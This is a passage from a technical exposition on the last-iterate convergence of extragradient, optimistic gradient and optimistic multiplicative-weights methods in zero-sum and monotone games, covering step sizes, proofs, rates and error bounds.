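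In 1980, Popov proved convergence for a much wider class of problems. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, writes that later authors proved weaker results because Popov's was not widely known.

### Approximating the implicit step

The rule that both methods imitate is the proximal point method, which steps along the gradient at the new profile:

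z_new = z - eta·F(z_new).

In the xy game, it brings play closer to equilibrium in every round, for any positive eta. But as with the implicit midpoint method, the players would have to solve for z_new, which generally requires knowing the whole game.

In an unconstrained matrix game, F(z) = Mz for a fixed matrix M. Solving for z_new gives a series, valid for small eta:

z_new = (I - eta·M + eta²·M² - eta³·M³ + ...)z.

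GDA keeps the first two terms. EG keeps three, because

z - eta·M(z - eta·Mz) = (I - eta·M + eta²·M²)z.

In the xy game M² = -I, so the third term is -eta²·z, a small pull straight towards the equilibrium.

OGDA approximates the new gradient by extrapolation. The gradient changed by F(w_t) - F(w_(t-1)) over the last round, and it will probably change by about as much over the next one. Adding this change to F(w_t) gives 2F(w_t) - F(w_(t-1)), the direction in the one-line form. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proves that for any smooth payoff function, one round of EG or OGDA differs from the implicit step by an amount that shrinks faster than eta² as eta goes to 0.

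The pull towards the equilibrium is of order eta², so it disappears as the step size eta goes to zero. Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, point out that GDA, EG and OGDA all lead to the same differential equation in this limit. In the xy game, play under that equation circles the equilibrium forever. The correction appears only in an equation that keeps the terms proportional to eta.

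With a fixed step, EG converges at a linear rate in the xy game. Shrinking the steps over time can slow convergence or prevent it. With steps of 1/t, the squares of the steps have a finite sum, so the distance to equilibrium levels off at about 74% of its starting value and play keeps circling. With steps of 1/√t, the distance shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√t.

### The xy game again

One round of EG in the xy game is

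x_new = (1 - eta²)x - eta·y,
y_new = (1 - eta²)y + eta·x.

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied by

(1 - eta²)² + eta² = 1 - eta² + eta⁴.

This is below 1 exactly when eta is below 1. It is smallest at eta = 1/√2, about 0.71, where it equals 3/4.

OGDA depends on two past profiles, so no single round has a fixed factor, but the long-run factor is easy to find. Write each profile as a complex number w = x + iy. The rule becomes

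w_(t+1) = (1 + 2i·eta)w_t - i·eta·w_(t-1).

A solution that multiplies w by a constant λ in every round must satisfy λ² = (1 + 2i·eta)λ - i·eta, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 - 4·eta²))/2 + i·eta.

For eta up to 1/2, the larger root has squared size (1 + √(1 - 4·eta²))/2, which falls from 1 to 1/2 as eta grows. Beyond 1/2, the square root becomes imaginary and the size of the larger root increases again. It reaches 1 at eta = 1/√3, about 0.577, and OGDA diverges for any larger eta.

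The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the distance per round, which for OGDA is the long-run factor.

| Step size | GDA | Proximal point | EG | OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 1.221 | 0.819 | 0.866 | 1.291 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 | 1.932 |

At eta = 0.1, 1,000 rounds shrink the distance to about 0.7% of its starting value under EG and 0.6% under OGDA. At eta = 0.7, EG is close to its best step size, but under OGDA the distance grows by 29% each round.

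An unconstrained game with payoff matrix A splits into separate copies of the xy game, one for each singular value of A (the factors by which A stretches vectors along its main directions). In the copy with singular value s, a step of eta acts like a step of eta·s, so the largest singular value limits eta and the smallest positive one usually determines the speed of convergence. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives exact conditions for invertible matrices, which imply that eta times the largest singular value must be below 1 for EG to converge. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proves that for OGDA this product must be below 1/√3, whatever the matrix. It also shows that if there are many equilibria, play converges to the one closest to the starting profile.

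### The cost in gradients

EG needs two gradients per update, while OGDA needs one. In self-play, the second gradient doubles the computation. Between real players, each EG update also takes two rounds of play, because a player can observe its gradient at the trial profile only if everyone actually plays that profile, even though nobody intends to keep it.

At the same small step size, OGDA makes about as much progress per round as EG, and about twice as much per gradient, because EG uses two gradients per round. In the xy game with eta = 0.1, 1,000 gradients give EG 500 updates and bring it to 8% of its starting distance from the equilibrium, compared with 0.6% for OGDA. If each method uses its best step size, cutting the distance a thousandfold takes EG 98 gradients and OGDA about 30.

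This advantage can reverse in larger games. If A has singular values of 1 and 0.1, progress in the slow direction determines the overall speed, so a longer step helps more. With the best fixed step for each method, a thousandfold reduction then takes roughly 2,800 gradients for EG and 4,100 for OGDA, because EG can use a step about 1.7 times as long. But these best steps are within about half a percent of the step size at which each method stops converging, and finding them requires knowing the singular values. For a player who has only a rough bound on the payoffs, OGDA's use of fewer gradients per round is the more dependable advantage.

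### Popov's proof

Formulas for the xy game do not cover projections, and on a simplex play may hit the boundary many times. Popov's proof does cover them. It shows that OGDA converges to an equilibrium on any closed convex strategy set, provided that the game is monotone, an equilibrium exists and

eta < 1/(3L),

where L is a number such that F(z) and F(w) never differ by more than L times the distance between z and w. The version here follows Orabona's restatement, which is for two-player convex-concave games. The same steps work for any monotone game.

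Let u be any equilibrium. The proof tracks the squared distance D_t from z_t to u, along with two movements:

- a_t is the squared distance between z_t and w_(t-1).
- c_t is the squared distance between w_t and z_t.

Because z_(t+1) is a projection, each round satisfies the standard inequality D_(t+1) ≤ D_t - ||z_(t+1) - z_t||² - 2·eta·g_t'(z_(t+1) - u). The last product is the sum of g_t'(z_(t+1) - w_t) and g_t'(w_t - u). By monotonicity, the second part is at least F(u)'(w_t - u), which is at least 0 because u is an equilibrium. We can therefore drop it from the bound, which leaves -2·eta·g_t'(z_(t+1) - w_t) as the last term.

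This is where the optimistic step pays off. The profile w_t is itself a projection, computed with the old gradient g_(t-1). Its projection inequality replaces g_t in the remaining term by the difference g_t - g_(t-1). The error is now proportional to how much the gradient has changed, not to its size, and L times the movement from w_(t-1) to w_t bounds that change. Going from w_(t-1) to w_t by way of z_t, and using 2ab ≤ a² + b² twice, gives

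D_(t+1) + (1 - 2·eta·L)·a_(t+1) + (1 - eta·L)·c_t ≤ D_t + eta·L·a_t.

Each a_t appears on the left with weight 1 - 2·eta·L and again on the right, one round later, with weight eta·L. Summing over all rounds leaves a net weight of 1 - 3·eta·L, which is positive exactly when eta is below 1/(3L). For such eta, the sums of all a_t and all c_t are therefore finite, so both movements go to zero. The distances D_t also stay bounded.

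**Why the limit is an equilibrium.** Steps that shrink to zero do not by themselves imply convergence, since play could drift forever in ever smaller steps. But a bounded sequence must return again and again to the neighbourhood of at least one point, called a cluster point. Call it v. Whenever z_t is close to v, w_t and z_(t+1) are close to it too, because the movements vanish. Passing to the limit in the update for z gives

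v = proj(v - eta·F(v)).

A projected gradient step from v leads back to v, which is equivalent to F(v)'(z - v) ≥ 0 for every profile z. So v is an equilibrium.

The one-round inequality holds for every equilibrium u, so we can set u = v. It then implies that D_t + eta·L·a_t never increases. This quantity becomes arbitrarily small when play comes close to v, and since it never increases, it stays small afterwards. The whole sequence therefore converges to v, and so do the profiles w_t that the players actually play.

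The proof does not require a unique equilibrium or one that uses every action. It gives no convergence rate for the last iterate, which requires a different argument. Its step-size limit of 1/(3L) is conservative, since OGDA converges in unconstrained matrix games with step sizes up to 0.577/L.

### Choosing the step size

*On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives a step-size limit of 1/L for EG with projections and 1/(3L) for Popov's method. Reasonable first step sizes are therefore about 0.3/L for OGDA and 0.7/L for EG.

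**Estimating L.** In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, L is the spectral norm of A (its largest singular value), which any numerical library can compute. If the matrix is too large for that, L can be estimated by multiplying a vector alternately by A and its transpose and rescaling it. A cruder bound is the largest absolute payoff times √(mn), for m and n actions, but it can be far too cautious. A 100 × 100 matrix with random entries between -1 and 1 has a spectral norm of about 11.5, but the bound is about 100, which would make the steps nearly nine times too short.

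On a simplex, adding a constant to every payoff has no effect on projected play because probabilities sum to 1, but it can make the spectral norm much larger. For example, adding 10 to every payoff in matching pennies raises the norm from 2 to 20, which lowers Popov's limit from 1/6 to 1/60. Computing the norm from a centred copy of A, in which every row and column has a mean of zero, gives 2 again and restores the limit to 1/6. The players still use the original payoffs for their gradients.

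**Too large a step.** In matching pennies, EG stops converging when eta reaches 0.5. At that step size, play starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.6 goes to (0.4, 0.7), (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3) and back to the start, with a gap of 0.6 in every round.

OGDA can fail in a more misleading way. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, ran it with eta = 0.7 on the xy game, with x and y both confined to the range from -4 to 8. Play never settled, but its average settled at a profile that is not an equilibrium, while the players' regret grew in proportion to time. Repeating a run with half the step size tests whether the original step was safe. If the gap of the profiles played levelled off before but now goes to zero, the original step was too large.

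A program that controls all players can also check L during the run by dividing the change in F between two successive profiles by the distance between them. This ratio never exceeds L, so if eta times the ratio exceeds 1/3, eta is too large and Popov's proof does not apply.

**Adaptive steps.** Real players usually cannot compute L, since it depends on everyone's payoffs. Hsieh and colleagues let each player set its own step from the gradients it has seen:

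eta_t = 1/√(tau + sum of the squared changes in the player's own gradient so far),

where tau is any positive number. If play settles, the changes have a finite sum and the step levels off above zero. If the opponents behave erratically, the step keeps shrinking roughly like 1/√t. This protects the player's regret, which grows no faster than √T against any opponent. A fixed step offers no such protection, and the regret can grow linearly once the others stop using the rule.

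If all players use the adaptive rule with projected gradients, their play converges to an equilibrium in every monotone game with smooth, convex losses and bounded strategy sets. Each player's regret also stays bounded. The theorem applies to two modified versions of OGDA. One gives all past gradients equal weight, and the other adds a pull towards the starting strategy whenever the step size shrinks.

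The rule takes steps that are too large before it reaches a safe size. In matching pennies with tau = 1, both players start with steps close to 1, while OGDA's step-size limit is about 0.29. The squared changes must add up to about 11 before the step falls below that limit, and a single change adds at most 8. Some early swings are therefore normal, and the theorem doesn't bound how long they last. A rough estimate of L still helps, because setting tau to 9L² makes the first step 1/(3L).

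### Where the two methods part

So far EG and OGDA have differed only in their limits on eta, but they behave very differently if the payoffs change from round to round. Suppose the loss alternates between xy and -xy, so the equilibrium is always x = y = 0. Both methods start at x = 1 and y = 0 with eta = 0.1, and for OGDA we assume that the previous round had the same x and y and a loss of -xy.

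| Rule | After the round with xy | After the round with -xy |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | (1, 0.1) | (1.01, 0) |
| EG | (0.99, 0.1) | (0.9901, 0) |
| OGDA | (1, 0.3) | (1.06, 0) |

Under EG, the players' strategies rotate one way and then back, leaving a small net movement towards the equilibrium. OGDA extrapolates from the last gradient, which now has the wrong sign. Its update is meant to subtract part of the old gradient from twice the new one, but the wrong sign turns the subtraction into addition, so the players take a triple step.

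Over two rounds, OGDA's long-run factor λ is the larger root of

λ² - (1 + 4·eta²)λ + eta² = 0.

At λ = 1 the left side is -3·eta², which is negative, so the larger root exceeds 1 and OGDA fails to converge here for every step size eta. After 1,000 rounds at eta = 0.1, EG has shrunk the distance to 0.7% of its starting value, while GDA has multiplied it by 145 and OGDA by about three million.

Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) discovered this difference in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*. In their example, the maximizing player picks two numbers and the payoff row alternates between (1, -1) and (-1, 1). The payoff depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so this is the same game with a step √2 times as long. They also prove that EG converges at a linear rate in every unconstrained bilinear game whose payoff matrices repeat periodically, if eta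 times the largest singular value among those matrices is below 1. In such games, the zero profile is an equilibrium of every matrix, and no EG round moves play further from it.

In *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same split on the simplex for the entropy versions of both methods, in a two-by-two game that alternates with its negative. Their convergence theorem for EG requires all the games in the period to share a single equilibrium that uses every action. If the equilibria differ, play has no single profile at which to settle.

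EG's advantage depends on taking both gradients from the same payoffs. A simulator can ensure this, but players who need a round of play to observe each gradient cannot. In the alternating game, they would take the trial step under xy and the real one under -xy. Each update would then multiply the squared distance by 1 + 3·eta² + eta⁴, and after 1,000 rounds at eta = 0.1 the distance would be about 1,700 times as large. The result is therefore a reason to prefer EG in simulations with changing payoffs, but not in a market where payoffs may change between two observations.

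### Payoffs that change but settle down

Changing payoffs do less harm if they approach a fixed game. In this setting, the matrix in round t is A + B_t, where B_t goes to zero. Feng, Fu and colleagues prove that in unconstrained games, EG and OGDA both converge to an equilibrium of the limiting game if the sizes of the B_t have a finite sum and the step size eta is below half the inverse of A's largest singular value. The sum is finite if the B_t shrink like 1/t^1.1, but not if they shrink like 1/t. With the same step limit, EG converges even without the finite sum, as long as B_t goes to zero. They do not settle whether OGDA does too.

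Chen and Yu extend the results to bounded strategy sets such as the simplex, and to sequences of games, with any number of players, that approach a monotone game. The games in the sequence need not share an equilibrium. If the disturbances have a finite sum, the last iterate of both methods converges, and the gap is at most a constant times the largest of three terms: 1/√T, the disturbance in round T, and the square root of the sum of all disturbances from round T/2 onwards.

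For disturbances that shrink like 1/t², that sum is of order 1/T, so the bound is of order 1/√T, the same rate Chen and Yu cite for a fixed game. For disturbances that shrink like 1/t^1.1, the bound falls only like 1/T^0.05, and halving it takes about a million times as many rounds. Play may converge much faster than this. In the unconstrained experiments of Feng and colleagues, it converged faster than their bound, and they conjecture that the bound can be improved.

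## How the strategy set and the game fix the speed

Popov's proof shows that OGDA converges, but not how fast. Later work found a uniform rate of order 1/√T for the gap and an instance-dependent linear rate. Both hold for EG and OGDA in a matrix game.

### A rate for every monotone game

Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Learning in Multi-Player Games*, proved the uniform rate for every monotone game with a finite Lipschitz constant, which is the L of Popov's proof. The strategy sets can be any closed convex sets. For EG with eta = 1/(√2·L),

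gap after T updates ≤ 6·D·d·L/√T,

where d is the starting distance from an equilibrium and D is the largest distance between two profiles. D is 2 if each of two players has a simplex. For OGDA with eta = 0.34/L, the constant is 26.82 instead of 6.

The result took about two years to reach this form. In 2020, Golowich and colleagues proved the rate for OGDA without constraints, also assuming that the derivative of F does not change too quickly. Matrix games satisfy this assumption automatically, but the theorem allowed step sizes of at most 1/(150L). Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel then removed the assumption for EG, still without constraints. The O(1/K) rate after K rounds in their title is for the squared norm of F, so it is the same rate. Cai and colleagues added constraints in 2022, which extended the result to the simplex.

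The averages of EG and OGDA have a better worst-case guarantee than their last iterates, with a gap of order 1/T in the same class of games. In a particular game, however, the last iterate can do better. Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Average-and Last-Iterate Lower Bounds for Optimistic Matrix Mirror-Prox*, use a game whose payoff matrix has rows (-1/2, -1) and (1, 0). At the only equilibrium, both players choose their first action. If they start from equal probabilities, OGDA with eta = 0.1 reaches the equilibrium within 20 rounds and stays there. The average still includes the starting profile, which has a gap of 1, so its gap after T rounds is at least 1/T.

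### The tangent residual

A convergence proof needs a quantity that measures the error and never rises. The gap can rise from one EG round to the next. The distance from equilibrium never rises under EG, but in some games it falls so slowly that no uniform rate holds. The norm of F meets both requirements when there are no constraints, but on a simplex it can be nonzero at equilibrium. For example, if one action always loses 1 and the other always loses 0, a player who never uses the first plays optimally, but the gradient is still (1, 0).

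Cai and colleagues solved the problem with the tangent residual, which ignores the part of the gradient that pushes against the boundary. A vector a belongs to the normal cone N(z) if a'(z' - z) ≤ 0 for every profile z', meaning that a points straight out of the strategy set or has no effect within it. The tangent residual is

r(z) = the smallest value of ||F(z) + a|| over all a in N(z).

The tangent residual is the length of the part of -F(z) that the players can follow without leaving the strategy set. If both players give every action positive probability, it is the norm of F after subtracting from each player's gradient the average of its entries. In the example with losses of 1 and 0, it is zero once the player puts no probability on the action with loss 1.

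A small residual guarantees a small gap. For any profile z' and any a in N(z), the product a'(z - z') is at least 0, so

F(z)'(z - z') ≤ (F(z) + a)'(z - z') ≤ D·||F(z) + a||.

Choosing the best a and the best deviations z' gives gap ≤ D·r(z).

In matching pennies at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the residual is 0.632. The EG round with eta = 0.1 from the previous section lowers it to 0.620, although it raises the gap.

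Another common measure, the natural residual, is the distance from z to proj(z - F(z)). It is also zero exactly at equilibrium, but Cai and colleagues found a bilinear game in which its square fell from 0.152 to 0.136 and then rose to 0.161 in two EG rounds.

The tangent residual also has a drawback, because it jumps at the boundary. If the player in the example above still uses the worse action with probability 0.001, the gap is 0.001 but the residual is 0.71. The residual drops to zero only when that probability is exactly zero. It is therefore better suited to proofs than to judging how close a run is to equilibrium.

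### From the best iterate to the last

The proof for EG has two steps. Let w be the trial profile and z_new the profile after the real step. The first step uses an inequality from Korpelevich's 1976 paper, which holds for the distance to any equilibrium:

(new distance)² ≤ (old distance)² - (1 - eta²L²)·||z - w||².

A squared distance cannot be negative, so the squared trial steps add up to at most d²/(1 - eta²L²) over the whole run. Among T rounds, at least one therefore has a squared trial step of at most 1/T times this bound. The residual after that round is at most (1 + eta·L + eta²L²)/eta times the length of its trial step, so at least one iterate has a residual of order 1/√T.

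The second step shows that the residual never increases, so the last iterate is at least as good as that one. Without constraints, this takes only a few lines. Write g, h and g_new for the gradients at z, w and z_new. The real step is z_new - z = -eta·h, so monotonicity gives

(g_new - g)'h ≤ 0.

The distance between w and z_new is eta·||h - g||. If eta is at most 1/L, the Lipschitz condition therefore gives

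||h - g_new|| ≤ ||h - g||.

Squaring both sides of this inequality and cancelling ||h||² leaves

||g_new||² ≤ ||g||² + 2h'(g_new - g).

The last term is at most 0 by the first inequality, so the norm of F does not rise.

With constraints, the argument also has to handle the projections. Cai and colleagues first found a proof by computer, using an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, and later simplified it to degree 2. For OGDA, the tangent residual alone can rise. A computer search found that adding a correction fixes this. In the notation of the previous section, the quantity

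r(z_(t+1))² + ||F(z_(t+1)) - F(w_t)||²

never rises if eta is below 1/(2L).

### Why the uniform rate cannot be faster

Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order 1/√T. It covers rules that compute each new profile as a linear combination of the last p profiles and their gradients, with the same coefficients in every round. OGDA without projections is such a rule with p = 2. The bound does not cover averaging or rules whose coefficients change over time, some of which reach 1/T in the last iterate. A companion paper, *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, covers EG.

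The hard games are unconstrained bilinear games, chosen after the rule and the number of rounds T are fixed. The constant in the bound depends on the rule, including its step size.

An unconstrained game with singular values 1 and s < 1 shows why this works. The players start at distance 1 from equilibrium, in the singular direction for s, and run EG with eta = 0.5 for 10,000 rounds. If each player can deviate by up to 1, the gap is s times the remaining distance, up to a factor of √2.

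| Singular value s | Distance after 10,000 rounds | s times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At s = 0.1, play has had plenty of time to converge. At s = 0.001, it has hardly moved, but the payoffs in that direction are so small that players gain little by deviating. The gain is largest between these values. After T rounds the distance is about exp(-eta²s²T/2), so s times the distance is largest at s = 1/(eta·√T), where it is about 0.61/(eta·√T).

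In each of these games, the error still shrinks by a constant factor each round. But the worst game for a longer run has a smaller s, so no single linear rate holds for all of them.

### Flat faces give a linear rate

The simplex is a polytope, meaning a bounded set with flat faces. On a polytope, the gap in a bilinear game is the largest of finitely many linear functions, so it rises from zero at a definite slope as play moves away from the equilibria. Since the gap is at most D times the residual, there is a constant C for each game such that

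distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ C·r(z) for every profile z.

This is called an error bound, and it turns the small decreases in Korpelevich's inequality into a linear rate. Write k for 1 + eta·L + eta²L². After an EG round, the residual is at most k·||z - w||/eta, so the new distance is at most C·k·||z - w||/eta. A large remaining distance therefore requires a long trial step, which in turn means a large decrease. Substituting this into the inequality gives

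(new distance)² ≤ (old distance)²/(1 + q), with q = (1 - eta²L²)·eta²/(k²C²).

Tseng used error bounds in 1995 to prove linear convergence for EG. Wei, Lee and colleagues did the same for OGDA in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization* (2021). They prove that, for eta up to 1/(8L), the squared distance after t rounds is at most 64/(1 + q)^t times its starting value, where q is now the smaller of 16·eta²/(81C²) and 1/2. The theorem covers every two-player zero-sum matrix game and every starting point.

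Strongly monotone games also have an error bound, with C = 1/mu, where mu measures the inward pull. In matrix games, C depends on the payoffs in a less obvious way.

### Near ties make the constant blow up

The game with rows (1/2 + δ, 1/2) and (0, 1), which the first section used to distinguish the gap from the distance, also shows how large C can become. Suppose the row player always chooses the first action and the column player always chooses the second. The row player gains nothing by switching and the column player gains only δ, so the residual is δ/√2. But at equilibrium the column player splits almost evenly between the two actions, so these strategies are about 0.7 away from equilibrium. C must therefore be at least about 1/δ.

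The column player's weak incentive also slows play. Under EG or OGDA, the probability of the column player's first action grows by only eta·δ/2 per round, and the row player's strategy does not change until that probability reaches its equilibrium value. The table uses eta = 0.5, which is within Popov's limit for OGDA in all three games.

| δ | Residual at the start | Distance at the start | C is at least | Rounds until the column player reaches its equilibrium strategy |
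|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.66 | 9.3 | about 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.70 | 99 | about 198 |
| 0.001 | 0.00071 | 0.71 | 999 | about 1,998 |

The delay here grows in proportion to C, so the linear bound, which allows for growth like C², is loose for this family. But in the unconstrained games above, C is 1/s and the number of rounds needed does grow like C². The delay is also harmless if only the gap matters, because the gap never exceeds δ during these rounds.

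Such delays come from near ties, where a tiny difference in payoffs rules out most of the equilibrium strategies that an exact tie would allow. An exact tie gives the game many equilibria but causes no such delay here. At δ = 0, the column player can choose its first action with any probability up to one half in equilibrium, and the error bound holds with C = 4. The profile that was 0.7 away from equilibrium at δ = 0.01 is an equilibrium at δ = 0.

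Wei and colleagues do not need a unique equilibrium for OGDA, because they measure the distance to the nearest equilibrium. In their test on a 5 × 5 game where the column player has a region of optimal strategies, OGDA converged at a linear rate. Play still settles at a single equilibrium, but which one can depend on the starting point, so two runs that end in different places may both have converged. Wei and colleagues' theorem for OMWU does assume a unique equilibrium.

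### What curved strategy sets lose

If the strategy set has a curved boundary, the linear rate can disappear even in a bilinear game with a single equilibrium. In an example by Wei and colleagues, each player picks a point (a, b) with a between 0 and 1/2, b between 0 and 1/4, and b ≥ a². The row player minimizes and the column player maximizes

x₂y₁ - x₁y₂.

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose (0, 0). Both players start at (1/2, 1/4) and stay on the curve b = a².

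When both players are at (u, u²), the row player's gradient is (-u², u), so its step points in direction (u², -u). Almost all of this step pushes into the curve, and the projection cancels that part. The remaining part, along the curve's direction (1, 2u), is u² - 2u² = -u². Each round therefore changes u by about -eta·u² and increases 1/u by about eta, so the distance falls like 1/t. With eta = 1/64, reaching u = 0.01 takes roughly 6,400 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction in u takes about ten times as many.

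The gap falls much faster, like 1/t³, because the best deviation at (u, u²) gains each player u³/4, which makes the gap u³/2. At u = 0.01, the gap is 0.0000005. On this curved set, losing the linear rate therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to know the equilibrium strategies precisely.

Wei and colleagues also give a general upper bound. If the residual is at least a constant times the distance to the power β + 1, with β > 0, the squared distance after t rounds is at most of order t^(-1/β). Their example satisfies this condition with β = 3, so the bound guarantees only that the distance falls at least as fast as t^(-1/6). The 1/t rate derived above is much faster, so this bound can also be very loose.

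Su and colleagues found the same behaviour in quantum zero-sum games, where each player chooses a quantum state instead of a probability distribution. With one qubit (a two-level quantum system) per player, each player's strategy set is a solid ball. In one such game, the distance under OGDA falls like 1/t and the gap like 1/t³ for every fixed step size up to 1/8.

In another of their games, every run in a family of starting points eventually converges at a linear rate, but the delay before this begins has no upper bound across the family. If the gap starts at ρ, it is still above ρ/2 after 1/(2·eta·√ρ) rounds. At eta = 1/8 and ρ = 0.000001, that is 4,000 rounds. On a polytope, by contrast, one constant C holds for all starting points in a given game.

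Players in a finite game choose from simplices, so they face this problem only if there is an added curved constraint, such as a limit on the Euclidean distance from a reference strategy.

### Which bound predicts a run

Whether the uniform or the linear bound is more useful depends on the product LC, which does not change if all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. The table compares the two bounds for EG with eta = 1/(√2·L), in a two-player matrix game with L = 1 and a starting distance of 1, where the uniform bound is 12/√T. The linear bound is on the distance, and the inequality gap ≤ √2·L·distance converts it into a bound on the gap.

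| Updates T | Uniform bound on the gap | Linear bound, LC = 2 | Linear bound, LC = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.0024 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | below 10^-27 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | far smaller still | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0038 | far smaller still | about 10^-11 |

At LC = 2, the linear bound is better throughout. At LC = 100, it is almost uninformative for the first 10,000 updates and becomes better than the uniform bound only after about two million. For LC between 10 and 1,000, this takes roughly 100 to 300 times (LC)² updates, so the uniform bound is better for shorter runs.

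Both bounds can be far larger than the number of updates EG needs. In matching pennies, L is 2 and C is 1/√2. Starting from p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the uniform bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 576,000 updates and the linear bound after 355, but EG needs at most 29. Because the bounds are guarantees, using them to forecast a running time will usually give a large overestimate.

C is also hard to find in a large game, because it depends on the worst ratio of distance to residual over all profiles. Cai and colleagues warn that the number of rounds before the linear rate begins may grow exponentially with the number of actions. In practice, the run itself is often the best guide to the rate. A linear rate appears as a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the error against the round number. Wei and colleagues saw such a line for OGDA on a random 32 × 32 game, in runs plotted over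 300,000 rounds.

The slope of such a line can change when players start or stop using an action. In the near-tie game with δ = 0.01 and eta = 0.5, the gap takes about 198 rounds to fall from 0.01 to 0.005. The row player then begins to use its second action, and under EG the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3% per round. Extrapolating from the first 150 rounds would greatly overestimate the length of the run.

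## Projected gradient or multiplicative weights

The rates in the previous section are for projected gradients. Many learners use multiplicative weights instead, because its regret depends on the number of actions n only through log n. With losses between 0 and 1, the standard regret bounds over T rounds are about √(T·log(n)/2) for multiplicative weights and √(nT) for projected gradients. For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, these bounds are about 1,860 and 31,600. Multiplicative weights also needs no projection, although projecting onto a simplex takes little more than sorting.

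For the last iterate the comparison reverses. OGDA has a uniform rate of order 1/√T, and OMWU has no uniform rate at all.

### The OMWU update

Let g_t = Ay_t be the losses of the row player's actions in round t. OMWU sets

x_(t+1)(i) ∝ x_t(i)·exp(-eta·(2g_t(i) - g_(t-1)(i))),

where ∝ means that the player rescales the results to sum to 1. The column player does the same with its own losses. In matching pennies at p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, with eta = 0.1 and no earlier gradient to subtract, the first round is the plain MWU step worked earlier, which raises the KL divergence from equilibrium to 0.1085. The second round moves p from 0.692 to 0.680 and q from 0.619 to 0.636, which brings the divergence back to 0.1076. From then on it keeps falling.

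If play starts from equal probabilities, multiplying the updates together gives

x_(t+1)(i) ∝ exp(-eta·(g_1(i) + ... + g_t(i) + g_t(i))).

This is the OFTRL form, in which the strategy depends on the total of all past losses, with the latest counted twice. Other OFTRL rules use the same totals with a different regularizer R and choose the x that minimizes x'(totals) + R(x)/eta.

OGDA differs from OFTRL with a squared-length regularizer at the boundary of the simplex, just as GDA differs there from the FTRL form of gradient play. This difference cannot arise with an entropy regularizer, because no probability reaches zero.

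### Convergence without a uniform rate

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2019) gave the first proof that OMWU's last iterate converges in matrix games. The proof assumes a unique equilibrium, equal starting probabilities and a small enough fixed step size eta. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current strategies falls by at least order eta³ per round until play is near the equilibrium, and from there the update is a contraction. The uniqueness assumption holds with probability one if the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, but it often fails in games with duplicate actions or built-in ties.

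Their proof needs extremely small step sizes. For two-by-two games, eta must be at most 4^(-3/b), where b is the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium. This bound is 1/4,096 in matching pennies and about 10^-181 when b is 0.01. Wei and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021. They proved a linear rate for any eta up to 1/8 when no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value, but the result still requires a unique equilibrium, and its constants depend on the game.

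In 2026, Orabona proved that OMWU converges to an equilibrium without assuming that the equilibrium is unique. The result holds for every smooth convex-concave loss on a pair of simplexes, from any start that gives every action positive probability, if eta is below 1/(3L). L bounds the change in losses, measured by the largest entry, relative to the change in strategy, measured by the sum of absolute differences. In a matrix game, L is at most the largest absolute payoff, so in matching pennies the result covers any eta below 1/3.

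Popov's proof does not carry over directly to OMWU, because it relies on play slowing down only near an equilibrium. Under OMWU, an action with probability 10^-9 gains almost no probability in one round, even if it is the best action. Play may therefore be slow just because it is near the boundary, and earlier attempts at a general proof had gaps at this point. Orabona's argument fills the gap with a proof by contradiction.

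1. Suppose play keeps returning to the neighbourhood of a profile v that is not an equilibrium. The actions that v uses must all do equally well, so some action that v does not use must do strictly better.
2. Near v, every round multiplies the probabilities of these better actions by at least some fixed factor above 1.
3. Such growth takes movement, as measured by KL divergence, and an inequality like Popov's limits the total movement. The better actions' probabilities therefore have a finite sum over the rounds spent near v. This makes their effect so small that, after some late visit, play never leaves the neighbourhood again.
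4. But then those probabilities grow exponentially forever, which is impossible close to v, where they are nearly zero.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this argument. Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 without solving it, and the model also failed until he gave it a document with everything he knew about the problem. The document included a version of the one-round inequality for profiles that are not equilibria, which he considers essential to step 3.

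### The hard two-by-two game

Orabona's theorem gives no rate, and a result from 2024 shows that no uniform rate is possible. Cai and colleagues proved it with the near-tie game from the previous sections, which has rows (1/2 + δ, 1/2) and (0, 1). For δ = 0.01, the row player's equilibrium strategy is about (0.990, 0.010) and the column player's is about (0.495, 0.505). Let p and q be the probabilities of their first actions. The row player's first action loses more than its second by

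-1/2 + (1 + δ)q,

and the column player's first action loses more than its second by

1 - (1 + δ)p.

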